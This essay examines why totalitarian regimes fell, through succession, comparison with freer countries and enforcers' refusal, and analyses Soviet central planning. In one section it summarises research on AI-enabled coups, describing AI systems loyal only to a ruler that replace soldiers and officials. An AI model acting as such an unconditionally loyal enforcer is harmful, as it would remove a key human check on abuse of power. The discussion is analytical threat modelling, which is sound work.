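# Why totalitarian regimes collapsed beyond succession, outside comparison and disloyal enforcers, and what AI would change

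## The three weaknesses and how totalitarian regimes ended

A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that tries to control and remake its subjects' whole lives, not only to keep them out of politics. An Italian anti-fascist coined the word in 1923. Historians apply it mainly to Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, and often to Mao's China and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. These regimes killed tens of millions of people, and most did not last long. The Khmer Rouge held power for less than four years and the Nazis for twelve. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, but it stopped killing its own citizens on a mass scale after the first 36.

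The three-weakness account is one explanation for why these regimes were short-lived. The first weakness is that leaders die and softer successors follow them. The second is that elites and subjects can compare their lives with life in freer countries. The third is that rulers depend on enforcers, such as soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to carry out their orders. The economist Bryan Caplan worked out the argument about succession and comparison, while the point about enforcers appears in recent work on AI and coups.

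AI might remove all three weaknesses. If they are the only causes of collapse, a regime that used AI to remove them could last indefinitely. But historians and economists also blame failed economic planning, false information reaching the ruler, loss of belief among elites, and states running out of money. If any of these could bring down a regime by itself, removing the three weaknesses would not be enough unless AI fixed that problem too.

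### What makes a regime totalitarian

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan (2008) estimates that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million civilians and argues that the rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. The main purpose of the brutality, he argues, was to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. People do not want to change that much, so the regime has to threaten them, and it makes the threats credible mainly by carrying them out on a massive scale. Some people cannot change, such as an aristocrat who cannot acquire proletarian origins, and for them the regime builds special prisons or resorts to mass murder.

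Caplan takes a standard list of totalitarian features from the historian Richard Pipes: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. He thinks they all follow from the aim of remaking human nature. If central command of the economy is part of what makes a regime totalitarian, then any damage done by planning is a result of totalitarianism itself, not just bad luck. But this feature fits the fascist regimes only loosely, since Hitler and Mussolini left most firms in private hands.

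Most dictatorships are milder than this. The political scientist Juan Linz, who studied Franco's Spain, came to think that most non-democracies resembled Franco's regime more than Stalin's or Hitler's, according to a conversation on Yascha Mounk's site. He called regimes like Franco's authoritarian. In *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, Linz and Stepan list four characteristics: limited pluralism, a "mentality" instead of a worked-out ideology, a somewhat constrained leadership, and weak mobilization of the public. In Spain, this combination was fairly stable for a long time.

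The line between totalitarian regimes and ordinary dictatorships is blurry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats totalitarianism as an ideal type, which no government realises perfectly. The distinction still matters here because a totalitarian regime can end in two ways. It can become an ordinary dictatorship, or it can lose power altogether. The Soviet regime arguably stopped being totalitarian in the 1950s and lost power in 1991. China's regime stopped being totalitarian after Mao's death in 1976 and is still in power.

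### Succession and comparison

An essay in Partisan Review (1988), published three years before the Soviet collapse, argued that totalitarianism is not a viable form of government and is "not built to last". Caplan is less sure that these regimes were bound to be short-lived. In extracts from his chapter posted on the blog Econlib (2005), he points out that totalitarianism hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk if its collapse was inherent, but that later rulers could learn from the collapse if the victims were just lucky.

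Caplan's own answer is succession, which he calls "the key to longevity". Stalin died in 1953 and the level of killing fell sharply. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving toward a market economy. In both countries the party stayed in charge, and the new leader chose to relax its control.

Caplan attributes the new leaders' softness to news of the gap between totalitarian states and freer ones, according to the summary of his argument in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact. Future leaders learn from such news that other forms of government exist, and it gives them a reason to want one.

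Caplan argues that while freer rivals exist, a regime that shields its future leaders from outside news will fall dangerously behind. It therefore has to let some of them see how its rivals live, and what they see demoralizes them. He draws two warnings from this. The first is about any technology that solves the succession problem, which is the risk that a dictator's successor loosens or loses control. The second is about political movement toward a world government, which would have no freer neighbour to be compared with or to fall behind.

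Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (quoted on Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because its profile describes the 5% as the risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism, a much stronger claim than Caplan's.

The claim that successors are softer describes a tendency at best, because it rests on few cases and some of them contradict it. Stalin succeeded Lenin and was a much harsher ruler. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without softening much.

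Caplan has offered a second mechanism that doesn't involve foreign countries. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a blog post about the political treatise inside George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he argues that the people who make a revolution are bloodthirsty risk-takers who believe in it. Once the regime is stable, party careers attract what he calls slightly squeamish, risk-averse opportunists, and after two generations they vastly outnumber the believers. He thinks Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, mostly fits his description of the opportunists.

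If this is right, the succession problem and the comparison problem are separate. A world government would remove outside comparison, but its third generation of officials would still be careerists. Stopping this drift into careerism would require keeping the founder alive or fixing his aims in place after his death.

Caplan has also cast doubt on part of the comparison argument. According to Orwell's treatise, citizens of Oceania may not meet foreigners because they would learn that what they had heard about them was lies. In the companion post on the treatise, Caplan finds this unconvincing. He thinks that contact with foreigners would not seriously endanger the system, and that the leadership's paranoia better explains the ban. This seems to conflict with his chapter, but the two can be reconciled. Orwell was writing about the average citizen, who can do little with what he learns, while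 Caplan's chapter is about potential successors, who may one day run the country. On that reading, a regime could survive widespread envy of the West among its subjects as long as its next leaders did not share it.

### The people who carry out orders

The argument about enforcers concerns a ruler who is still alive and in charge. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make it in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper is about how a small group could use AI to seize a state, including a democracy, rather than why past dictatorships fell, but its starting point applies to any ruler. A ruler needs personnel for military force, civil servants to govern, and a broad workforce for economic output. This spreads power through society whether the ruler likes it or not, and the paper describes people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power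 throughout history.

Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that check. A ruler could replace soldiers with robots, and officials and workers with AI systems, all built to obey him alone. Strikes would lose their force because he would no longer need the strikers. He could even discard the allies who had helped him to power. He would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

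Davidson and colleagues do not think AI systems would be this loyal by default, because they expect pressure to make the systems follow the law. But they worry that a head of state could push for loyalty instead, and that a war or an emergency could rush the decision. They also think it is hard to specify what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal.

Two cases support the claim that enforcers matter. In Romania in December 1989, the army first fired on protesters and within days sided with them. A firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu on Christmas Day. In Moscow in August 1991, hard-liners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city, but they never got their elite units to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

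Yet enforcers had obeyed for decades. Stalin's secret police carried out his purges even when the purges reached their own ranks. German soldiers were still fighting in April 1945. Chinese troops fired on demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, six months before the Romanian army changed sides. Rulers depended on enforcers all along, but refusals large enough to topple a government were rare and tended to come late. Dependence alone therefore cannot explain why soldiers who would have fired in 1956 would not do so in 1989 or 1991.

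Jie (Jason) Lian, a researcher at Harvard's Ash Center, argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that AI surveillance has not solved the enforcer problem. A camera network may pick out a dissident in a crowd, but somebody still has to arrest her, and the regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian expects the costs for autocrats to rise in ways they have not foreseen.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (April 2026) that digital surveillance can chill speech, identify opponents and help a regime scale up coercion, at least in the short run.

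The Chinese government appears to see the same problem and to want a way around it. According to Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, the present system is corrupt, costly and labor-intensive. The Party wants to replace it with one that needs few people, in which AI works through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

Lian and the Forethought paper disagree less than they seem to. Lian is describing AI used for surveillance, and his objection holds as long as people make the arrests. Davidson and his colleagues are describing AI that also acts, which they say requires systems far more capable than those of early 2025, deployed in armies and ministries. The dispute is over whether machines will take over the physical work of coercion. Until they do, better surveillance lets a dictator identify more opponents, but he still needs the same police to arrest them.

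### How the regimes ended

The main cases, with the events that ended or softened each regime, look like this.

| Regime | In power | Softened or ended | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascist Italy | 1922–1943 | Ended July 1943 | Allied landing in Sicily; the Fascist Grand Council voted against Mussolini and the king had him arrested. A German-backed remnant lasted until April 1945 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Ended May 1945 | Military defeat and occupation by the Allies |
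| Khmer Rouge | 1975–1979 | Ended January 1979 | Vietnamese invasion |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | Softened after 1953; ended December 1991 | Stalin's death, then Khrushchev's reforms; later the failed coup of August 1991 and the departure of the republics |
| Communist Eastern Europe | Late 1940s–1989 | Mostly ended 1989 | Mass protests and negotiations, once Moscow would no longer send troops |
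| China | 1949–present | Softened after 1976 | Mao's death and Deng's rise; the Party still rules |

A proximate cause is the event that ended a regime, and an underlying cause is the condition that made that event possible or fatal. Losing the Second World War was the proximate cause in both Italy and Germany, but Italy also had a weakness at the top that Germany did not have to the same degree. In Italy, one successful landing was enough for Mussolini's own colleagues to turn on him and for the king to find men willing to arrest him. In Germany, a group of officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed, and the regime fought on until foreign armies met in the middle of the country.

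Foreign armies ended or broke three of the six regimes, and the three-weakness account doesn't account for them. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a newer profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare (2024) instead attributes the fall of such regimes to some combination of external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem. Clare lists external competition first because totalitarian states threaten everyone else and meet violent opposition, and gives Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, the Empire of Japan and the Khmer Rouge as examples.

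Only succession appears on both lists under the same name. Clare's category of internal resistance overlaps with the enforcer point, since a crowd rarely brings down a government whose troops are willing to shoot, but it is also broader. Svolik (2012), a study of authoritarian rule that uses game theory, treats the masses and the elites who rule with a dictator as separate threats to him. A politburo colleague who plots to take the top job isn't disobeying an order, so the enforcer argument covers him poorly. Clare's category can cover him because it includes competing political groups. Clare's list has no separate heading for comparison with freer societies, although Caplan's theory of succession depends on that comparison.

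The totalitarian regimes destroyed by war mostly chose those wars. Germany attacked the Soviet Union, and the Khmer Rouge raided Vietnam for years before the Vietnamese invaded. Some of those choices may reflect the bad information that reaches dictators. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* suggests this about Hitler's attack. There is a case for leaving war out, because a defeat can look like bad luck that reveals little about how a regime works. But if bad information led to these wars, the defeats were less accidental than they seem.

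### Three questions for any further cause

Other weaknesses could easily be added to these three. The fictional treatise in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* lists four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest from outside, misrule bad enough to rouse the masses, a strong and discontented middle group, and the loss of the rulers' confidence and will to govern. The second and fourth are similar to failed planning and elite disbelief. Whether these belong with the three weaknesses depends on the answers to three questions.

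A proposed cause of a regime's collapse must have been present before the collapse began. When a state is collapsing, shops empty, officials stop believing in the regime, and tax money fails to arrive. If these problems appeared only after the collapse had started, they are symptoms of it.

A proposed cause of collapse is a separate weakness if it could end a regime whose three weaknesses had been fixed. History has no clean example of such a regime, so the test requires a thought experiment. In this imagined regime, the ruler never dies, or his successors share his aims exactly. Nobody in the country has a freer society to compare it with, and the enforcers, human or machine, never refuse an order. A cause that could not destroy this regime may still be important, because it may explain why successors softened or soldiers stopped obeying. But it would have contributed to collapse through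 one of the three weaknesses, so a regime that had fixed them would survive it.

If party officials lost faith only because they had travelled abroad and seen how people lived there, their loss of faith is an example of outside comparison rather than a fourth weakness.

Military defeat is a clear example of a cause that the three weaknesses leave out. Germany was being defeated by the winter of 1942–43 at the latest. Hitler remained in command until the last days of the war, no softer successor had loosened control, and most of his soldiers were still following orders, yet the Allied armies destroyed the regime. A world government would have no foreign army to fear, so this omission matters only for regimes that still have rivals.

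## Why centrally planned economies failed to use resources well

Communist governments owned nearly all industry and told managers what to produce. Many economists think this system was bound to waste resources, and some think the waste brought the regimes down. This explanation applies only to the Soviet Union and the states that copied it, because the fascist regimes left most firms private.

Arguments against central planning often conflate three problems. Planners may not know what a resource is worth, they may not know the local facts that a good decision depends on, and the people who carry out the plan may gain by working against it. Solving one does not solve the others. Even with honest managers and a perfect inventory, a planner would still have to decide whether a ton of steel should go into a bridge or a tractor. And if the planner knew the value of everything, factory managers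 could still profit from hiding spare capacity.

### Valuing resources without markets

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Mises argued that without market prices for capital goods, such as machines and steel, planners cannot tell which use of resources is worth most. Economists call this the economic calculation problem. Mises accepted that a socialist government could choose between finished goods, since anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but he thought it would have difficulty deciding how to make them.

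His example is a new railroad. It will make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it uses labor, iron, coal and machinery. To find out whether the savings exceed the costs, someone has to express them all in a common unit, which in a market economy is money. A builder who wants iron has to outbid everyone else who wants it, so the price of iron reflects what it would be worth in other uses. If the state owns all the iron, nobody bids for it and no such price forms. The government can still set a price, but it will not reflect what the iron would be worth elsewhere.

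Some Marxists proposed counting hours of labor instead. Mises answered with an example of two products that each take ten hours to make, including one hour for each unit of raw material. The first needs eight hours of work and two units of the material, while the second needs nine hours and one unit. Counting labor hours gives them the same value, even though the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

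Mises allowed an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changes, because planners could keep copying the arrangements a market had left behind. He also thought state-owned firms inside a market economy could cope, since they could buy at market prices and imitate private competitors at home and abroad. By the same reasoning, the Soviet Union could consult world prices, but a planned economy covering the whole world would have no outside market to consult.

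In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a socialist government could have meaningful prices without private owners. Jacek Kochanowicz describes Lange's version in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Households buy consumer goods in a free market, and a Central Planning Board announces a price for every input. Each manager takes these prices as given, chooses the cheapest combination of inputs, and produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The Board raises the price of steel if it runs short and lowers it if steel piles up unsold. After enough rounds of trial and error, supply matches demand at roughly the price a market would have reached.

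Lange thought this would improve on a real market, because nobody would live off owning capital and the Board could plan long-term investment without being swayed by short-term opinion. He also joked that the planners should put up a statue of Mises for making socialists face the problem.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, answered Lange in 1940 by asking why managers would follow the rules. The Board would need many inspectors to check the managers' calculations, and they would also have to work out whether some method a manager never tried would have been cheaper. In a market, a competitor who finds the cheaper method takes the customers, so no inspector has to discover it. Hayek also pointed out that many capital goods, such as ships and specialized machines, are made to order, so a board has no standard item to price.

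### Knowledge that planners cannot collect

Hayek (1945) argued more broadly, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that the facts a planner needs are scattered among people, and often unspoken or short-lived. Economists call this the knowledge problem. A foreman knows that one of his machines stands idle on Thursdays. A shipper earns his living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Hayek argued that this knowledge is as useful as engineering knowledge, but that it cannot reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

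Prices avoid this difficulty. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

This argument is a stronger objection to planning by command than to Lange's scheme, in which managers would use their own local knowledge and the Board would only adjust prices. It weighs against Lange's scheme mainly where conditions change faster than a board can revise prices. But no communist government ran that scheme in full. The Soviet government sent orders to its factories, which required planners to know in advance what each factory could do.

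### What managers gained by working against the plan

When a superior gives a subordinate an order and the resources to carry it out, the subordinate is tempted to shirk or steal. The economic historian Mark Harrison calls this "the fundamental problem of command" in his 2004 paper of the same name. The temptation took several forms in Soviet industry.

One cause of waste was what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint, a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses. A private firm that wastes steel loses money and may close, so its manager pays attention to the price of steel. A Soviet manager expected his ministry to rescue him with a subsidy or a loan. He could lose his bonus if he ran out of steel but lost very little by overpaying for it, so he asked for as much as he could get. When every manager does this, there are shortages however much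 steel the country makes.

Soft budgets also made it harder to reduce waste through better prices. Soviet officials wanted factories to save energy, but *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) explains that raising the price had little effect on customers who were spending the state's money. Most factories, farms and homes had no meters anyway. By 1988 the Soviet Union used energy equivalent to 0.99 tons of oil for every $1,000 of output, compared with an average of 0.41 tons in the rich countries of the OECD.

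The soft budget constraint had been useful earlier, though. In the 1930s the Soviet countryside had millions of people with too little to do. A firm that has to cover its costs stops hiring when another worker would add less than his wage, but a firm with a soft budget keeps hiring. Allen simulated the Soviet economy under both rules, with the same heavy investment in industry. The stock of capital outside agriculture in 1939 was 259 billion rubles with hard budgets and 318 billion, or 23% more, with soft ones. Forcing peasants onto collective farms, the policy that caused the famine of the early 1930s, added only another 8%.

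Another problem was the ratchet, the planners' usual practice of basing a factory's target for next year on its output this year. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tractors a month but could make 120. If the manager makes 118, he earns a bonus once and then faces a target of 118 for good. If he makes 102, he still earns a bonus and keeps spare capacity for a bad year. An able manager therefore produced less than he could and hid this from his superiors.

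New technology was risky for similar reasons. Switching to a new product or process slows production for a while, which could cost the manager his bonus. According to Allen, the organization that made two-thirds of Soviet oil-field equipment switched its research facilities to current production to meet demand for drilling rigs. But he also reports that engineers at Soviet cement plants experimented a good deal and made their kilns more efficient.

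### How material balances worked

Soviet planners coordinated the economy with material balances, which were accounts of the supply and use of each important good, mostly in physical units such as tons. The political leadership first set priorities, such as more steel and more tanks. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned these priorities into provisional output targets, which ministries divided among their factories.

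Each factory then reported what inputs it would need. Managers expected Gosplan to cut their requests, so they asked for more than they needed. They also had reason to understate what they could produce. Gosplan's staff knew managers did this but could not tell which requests were padded or by how much.

For each good, the staff then compared a column of sources (production, imports and existing stocks) with a column of uses (other industries, construction, consumers, exports and reserves). Requests usually exceeded supply, and correcting the balance for one good upset the balance for others.

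Suppose each ton of steel takes one ton of coal to make, and mining each ton of coal uses up a tenth of a ton of steel. The government wants 100 more tons of steel for tanks. That takes 100 tons of coal, which takes 10 more tons of steel, which takes 10 more tons of coal, and so on, until the country has to produce about 111 extra tons of each. A planner who orders only the first 100 tons of each leaves the economy about 11 tons short of both. The calculation is easy with two goods, but Gosplan had balances for thousands, and for decades its staff worked mostly by hand.

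Planners therefore rarely followed the effects all the way through. They cut requests, told factories to manage with less material per unit, and bargained with ministries that resisted. The year began with a plan that balanced on paper, but some deliveries were certain to fail. When they did, the military and heavy industry usually got supplies first, and consumer industries got what was left.

Managers adapted to shortages by hoarding materials, keeping more workers than they needed, making their own spare parts, and sending fixers around the country to trade favors for supplies. Each practice made sense for the individual factory, but hoarding took goods out of circulation and made the shortages worse, which gave everyone more reason to hoard.

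All three problems are visible here. Managers kept their local knowledge from Gosplan because the bonus system penalized them for sharing it. Because the balances measured steel in tons, even a perfect set could have shown only that there was enough for every planned use, not whether the steel would have been worth more elsewhere.

### The Soviet slowdown

If planning is this wasteful, the Soviet economy grew surprisingly fast for forty years. Official statistics exaggerated the growth, but the true rate can still be estimated. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, compares three estimates of annual growth from 1950 to 1987. The official figure is 5.2%, while the CIA and Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who was one of the sharpest critics of the official numbers, both put it at 3.8%. All three estimates show growth slowing.

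The figures below, in percent per year, come from Allen, who took them from the economist Gur Ofer. Productivity means the part of output growth not explained by growth in labor, capital and land.

| Period | Output | Labor | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
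| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

The government was still adding capital at more than 6% a year in the early 1980s, but getting very little extra output from it. Planning may have stopped producing better technology, but the rules that discouraged innovation cannot easily explain why productivity stopped growing around 1970, because they had been in place since the 1930s.

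In 1970 the American economist Martin Weitzman suggested that productivity had not stalled at all. The usual calculation assumes that capital can replace labor fairly easily. Weitzman estimated how easily it did so in the Soviet Union, using the formula

Y = A[hK^(−ρ) + (1 − h)L^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and A and h are constants. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 + ρ), measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At zero they are like shovels and diggers, and a second shovel does nothing for a man who already has one. The usual calculation assumes a value of 1. Weitzman's estimate was 0.403.

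With a value that low, the return on new capital falls quickly. By Weitzman's estimates, 1% more capital raises output by 0.64% when capital per worker equals one unit in his equation, by 0.39% at twice that level, and by 0.19% at four times that level. Allen put Weitzman's equation and the historical investment rates into a standard growth model, which reproduced Soviet output per head in 1989 to within 10%.

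Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, repeated the exercise with newer data and again found a low elasticity. They also found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, allowing for the country's levels of investment and education. Japan and South Korea relied just as heavily on accumulating capital, but did not see the same fall in returns.

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple econometric error in the estimate and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. According to slides by Saul (2017), the error had put artificial jumps in technical progress between one decade and the next. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but said that a modified version of their model still gave a low elasticity. The slowdown is well established, but how much of it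 is attributed to falling returns to capital rather than stalled productivity depends on how the model treats technical progress.

Allen doubts that Soviet technology ever had a low elasticity. Japan was poorer than the Soviet Union in 1950, and both countries raised investment to more than a third of output by 1989. By then Japan's output per head was $17,757 and the Soviet Union's was $7,078, although similar machines were available to both. Allen argues that the Soviet government wasted its investment after about 1970, and that an economist who fits an equation to data on wasted capital will find that capital adds little to output.

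His two main examples are steel and mining. In steel, the government switched from building new plants to refitting old ones. Between 1975 and 1985, the industry's capital grew by 55% and its workforce also grew, but its output rose by only 10%. In mining, the cheap deposits in the west of the country were running out, so the government spent enormous sums on developing Siberia. The coal industry's capital grew by 62% over the same ten years, but its output rose by only 4%. Japan, which had little coal or ore of its own, bought them wherever they were cheapest.

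These look like the mistakes Mises predicted, but the planners could work out the cost, at least roughly, and the government went ahead anyway. Many of the Siberian mines would have lost money at world prices. The leadership had access to those prices but ignored them because it wanted the country to be self-sufficient. Gosplan's own studies found that adding steel capacity at old plants cost 55% more than at new sites. Allen concludes that managers carried out the plans and that the plans made no sense. That doesn't entirely fit his evidence, since he also reports that managers used the refitting money to stockpile labor and equipment for future targets.

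The end of surplus farm labor helps explain the timing. As long as millions of peasants were underemployed, almost any new factory raised output, even if it was a poor investment. By the 1970s this surplus had run out. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985. Without spare workers, growth depended on choosing the right investments and closing bad plants, the tasks planners handled worst.

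Military spending is the other common explanation for the Soviet slowdown. The CIA estimated that it rose from 12% of output in the late 1960s to 16% in the early 1980s. Allen calculates that redirecting the whole increase would have raised civilian investment by only a ninth. He thinks the military did more damage by taking the best engineers and scientists. If their loss caused the entire fall in productivity growth, it would account for more than half of the slowdown. But Easterly and Fischer found only a modest effect of defense spending, and a passage quoted on the blog Nintil cites their study as evidence that civilian research grew substantially between 1959 and 1984. Allen's figure of more than half is therefore better read as an upper limit.

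### Slow growth or collapse

Inefficiency alone does not explain why the Soviet economy collapsed. Output per head did not grow in 1985, rose by between 0.3% and 3.1% in each of the next four years, and began to fall in 1990. Real incomes then dropped by a third in four years. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, argues from these figures that an economy that had been inefficient for sixty years and was still growing in 1989 did not collapse simply because it was inefficient. According to a passage on Nintil, studies of how badly Soviet planners allocated resources found losses of 10% at most, which the economist Peter Murrell thought too small to bring down a system.

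Harrison's explanation is that the command economy was stable as long as people believed in its punishments. He models it as a game between a dictator and a producer, who stands for workers and managers. The dictator can pay to monitor production, which prevents theft and allows him to reward effort and punish shirking. The producer then decides whether to work hard. Let f be the extra output from hard work, s what producers would steal if nobody were watching, m the cost of monitoring, r the reward, e the cost of effort to the producer, and p the punishment for shirking. If both believe that the dictator will keep his promises, hard work pays for both of them when

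f + s − m > r > e − p

The left side is the largest reward the dictator can give, and the right side is the smallest the producer will accept. Suppose f is 10, s is 4, m is 6, e is 9 and p is 5. The dictator can give up to 8 and the producer will accept as little as 4, so a reward of 5 suits both. If the producer stops believing in the punishment, she wants at least 9, which is more than the dictator can give. Effort then collapses, although the technology and the plan haven't changed.

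Harrison thinks the gap between the two sides had been narrowing since the Second World War. Sending a worker to a labor camp or a worse job wasted more output as workers became more skilled, and products became harder to monitor as they became more varied. He uses Communist Party membership as a rough measure of the effort spent on monitoring, since members in every workplace checked what managers reported. Membership grew from under 1% of adults in the early 1920s to 9% in the late 1980s. By then, he suggests, the system depended on a reputation for brutality that Stalin had earned and his successors had mostly not had to test.

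In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov tightened labor discipline, and effort improved for a few years. In 1987 Gorbachev reduced plan assignments in the hope that managers would work harder for profit. In the summer of 1989 workers went on strike for higher pay, and the government gave them concessions instead of punishing them. Output began to fall the following year. A former Soviet official told a journalist, "Now they've stopped telling us what to produce, so we don't produce anything."

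This account fits the dates better than the theory that planning was doomed from the start. It is still one model fitted to one country after the event, and between 1989 and 1991 the republics were also breaking away, trade with Eastern Europe was collapsing, and the government was printing money to cover its deficits. Harrison gives little weight to the loss of trade, because there is only weak evidence that the economies of the smaller republics, which depended on it most, shrank more than Russia's did.

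If he is right, bad planning did most of its political damage through the succession problem. Gorbachev, a softer successor, tried to repair a slow economy by relaxing the coercion that held it together. The government chose not to use force against the strikes of 1989, so soldiers had no order to refuse. A ruler who never died or softened might have kept the same economy going much longer.

In Harrison's model, the cost of monitoring and rewards can rise until coercion is no longer worthwhile, even for a ruler whose threats everyone believes. He expects that this would eventually have happened in the Soviet Union, but he gives no date. That would make planning a separate weakness, though a slow one. This weakness depends on monitoring staying expensive, which AI might change.

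### Comparison with richer countries

How well the Soviet economy performed depends on the comparison. Allen finds that from 1928 to 1970 it outgrew every country that had started at a similar income, except Japan. In a summary for the Independent Institute, Harrison says that the Soviet economy began and ended at about the world average. But Stalin had promised to catch up with and overtake the advanced capitalist countries, and his successors judged themselves by that promise. For a while the Soviet Union seemed to be catching up. Its output per head rose from a third of Western Europe's in 1929 to about half in 1964. It was still about half in 1973, but then fell behind again.

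Harrison thinks comparison with the West affected how hard people worked. An increasingly educated workforce was getting more accurate information about Western living standards, which made the rewards the regime could offer look worse. In the inequality above, this raises the reward that producers demand. The evidence is indirect. In a survey of nearly 3,000 people who had emigrated in the Brezhnev years, three-quarters wrongly believed that Soviet productivity was falling, and most of those blamed poor incentives. Harrison does not think disappointment was enough by itself, since people in most countries want more than they can afford.

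Empty shops caused some discontent even without foreign comparison. But the worst shortages came late. Maltsev cites official statistics, published around 1990, in which 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops. The collapse had begun by then, so these figures are better evidence of its effects than of its cause.

A planned economy that covered the whole world would not face the pressure of outside comparison, but it would also lose the help the Soviet Union got from market economies. In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet planners needed 21,000 kilometers of wide steel pipe to bring gas from Siberia. Building the mills to make it at home would have taken too long, so they bought nearly all of it abroad.

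## Whether AI could make central planning work

### A plan for two goods

Suppose an economy makes only steel and coal. Each unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 units of coal to make, and each unit of coal takes 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 units of coal. The government wants 60 units of steel and 30 of coal left over for final use. Output has to cover both the industries' own needs and the government's, so

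x = Ax + d, with A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]] and d = (60, 30)

Here x is the list of outputs, A is the table of input needs, and d is final demand. The solution is x = (105, 80). The industries use 45 units of steel and 50 of coal, which leaves the 60 units of steel and 30 of coal that the government wanted.

Suppose the mines overstate their need for steel by a fifth, reporting 0.36 instead of 0.3. The plan now calls for about 112.5 units of steel and 83.3 of coal. It still balances exactly, so the arithmetic doesn't reveal the lie. The mines receive 30 units of steel but need only 25, so they can hoard 5. Producing that surplus takes another 2.5 units of steel and 3.3 of coal.

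Computers can do sums like this quickly. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, solved a system with 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. But faster calculation would not have revealed that the mines' report was false.

The equation also takes the method of production as given. It shows how much steel a plan needs, but not whether the steel should go into a bridge or a tractor. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a way to answer that question, now called linear programming. It finds the best use of limited resources and also produces a "shadow price" for each of them. If one more ton of steel would let the economy produce another $300 worth of consumer goods, the shadow price of steel is $300 a ton. A project that uses a ton of steel and yields only $200 worth of goods therefore wastes steel, even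 if nobody has ever bought or sold any.

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, restates Kantorovich's result for an economy in which no human works. Consumer goods have ordinary prices, measured from what people buy, while goods that only factories use have shadow prices. No small change can improve a plan if, at these prices, every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. The test can miss a better plan that is very different from the current one, and it assumes that technology does not change.

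This is a good answer to Mises, but it requires the planner to know what every process uses and produces, including those not in use. Factory managers may be able to report what their present method needs, but nobody can look up what an untried method would need.

There is also a dispute about whether a computer could find the best plan for a whole economy before the data went out of date. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that no known algorithm could solve a realistic version of this problem exactly in that time, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved quickly). It accepts that markets don't find the exact optimum either, and does not claim that an approximate plan would do worse than a market. An approximate plan may be enough for a ruler.

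### Earlier hopes for computers

Long before modern AI, socialists hoped that computers would make central planning work. In 1967 Oskar Lange returned to his trial-and-error scheme of the 1930s and called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age," in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*. He thought an electronic computer could solve the equations in under half a second.

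*AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and philosophy, describes two attempts to build such systems. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to manage the whole Soviet economy, and the CIA set up a task force in response. The network would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the Soviet authorities refused to pay for it. In 1971 Chile's socialist government began Project Cybersyn, in which factories sent figures by telex and statistical software flagged unusual ones for managers to deal with. A military coup ended the project two years later.

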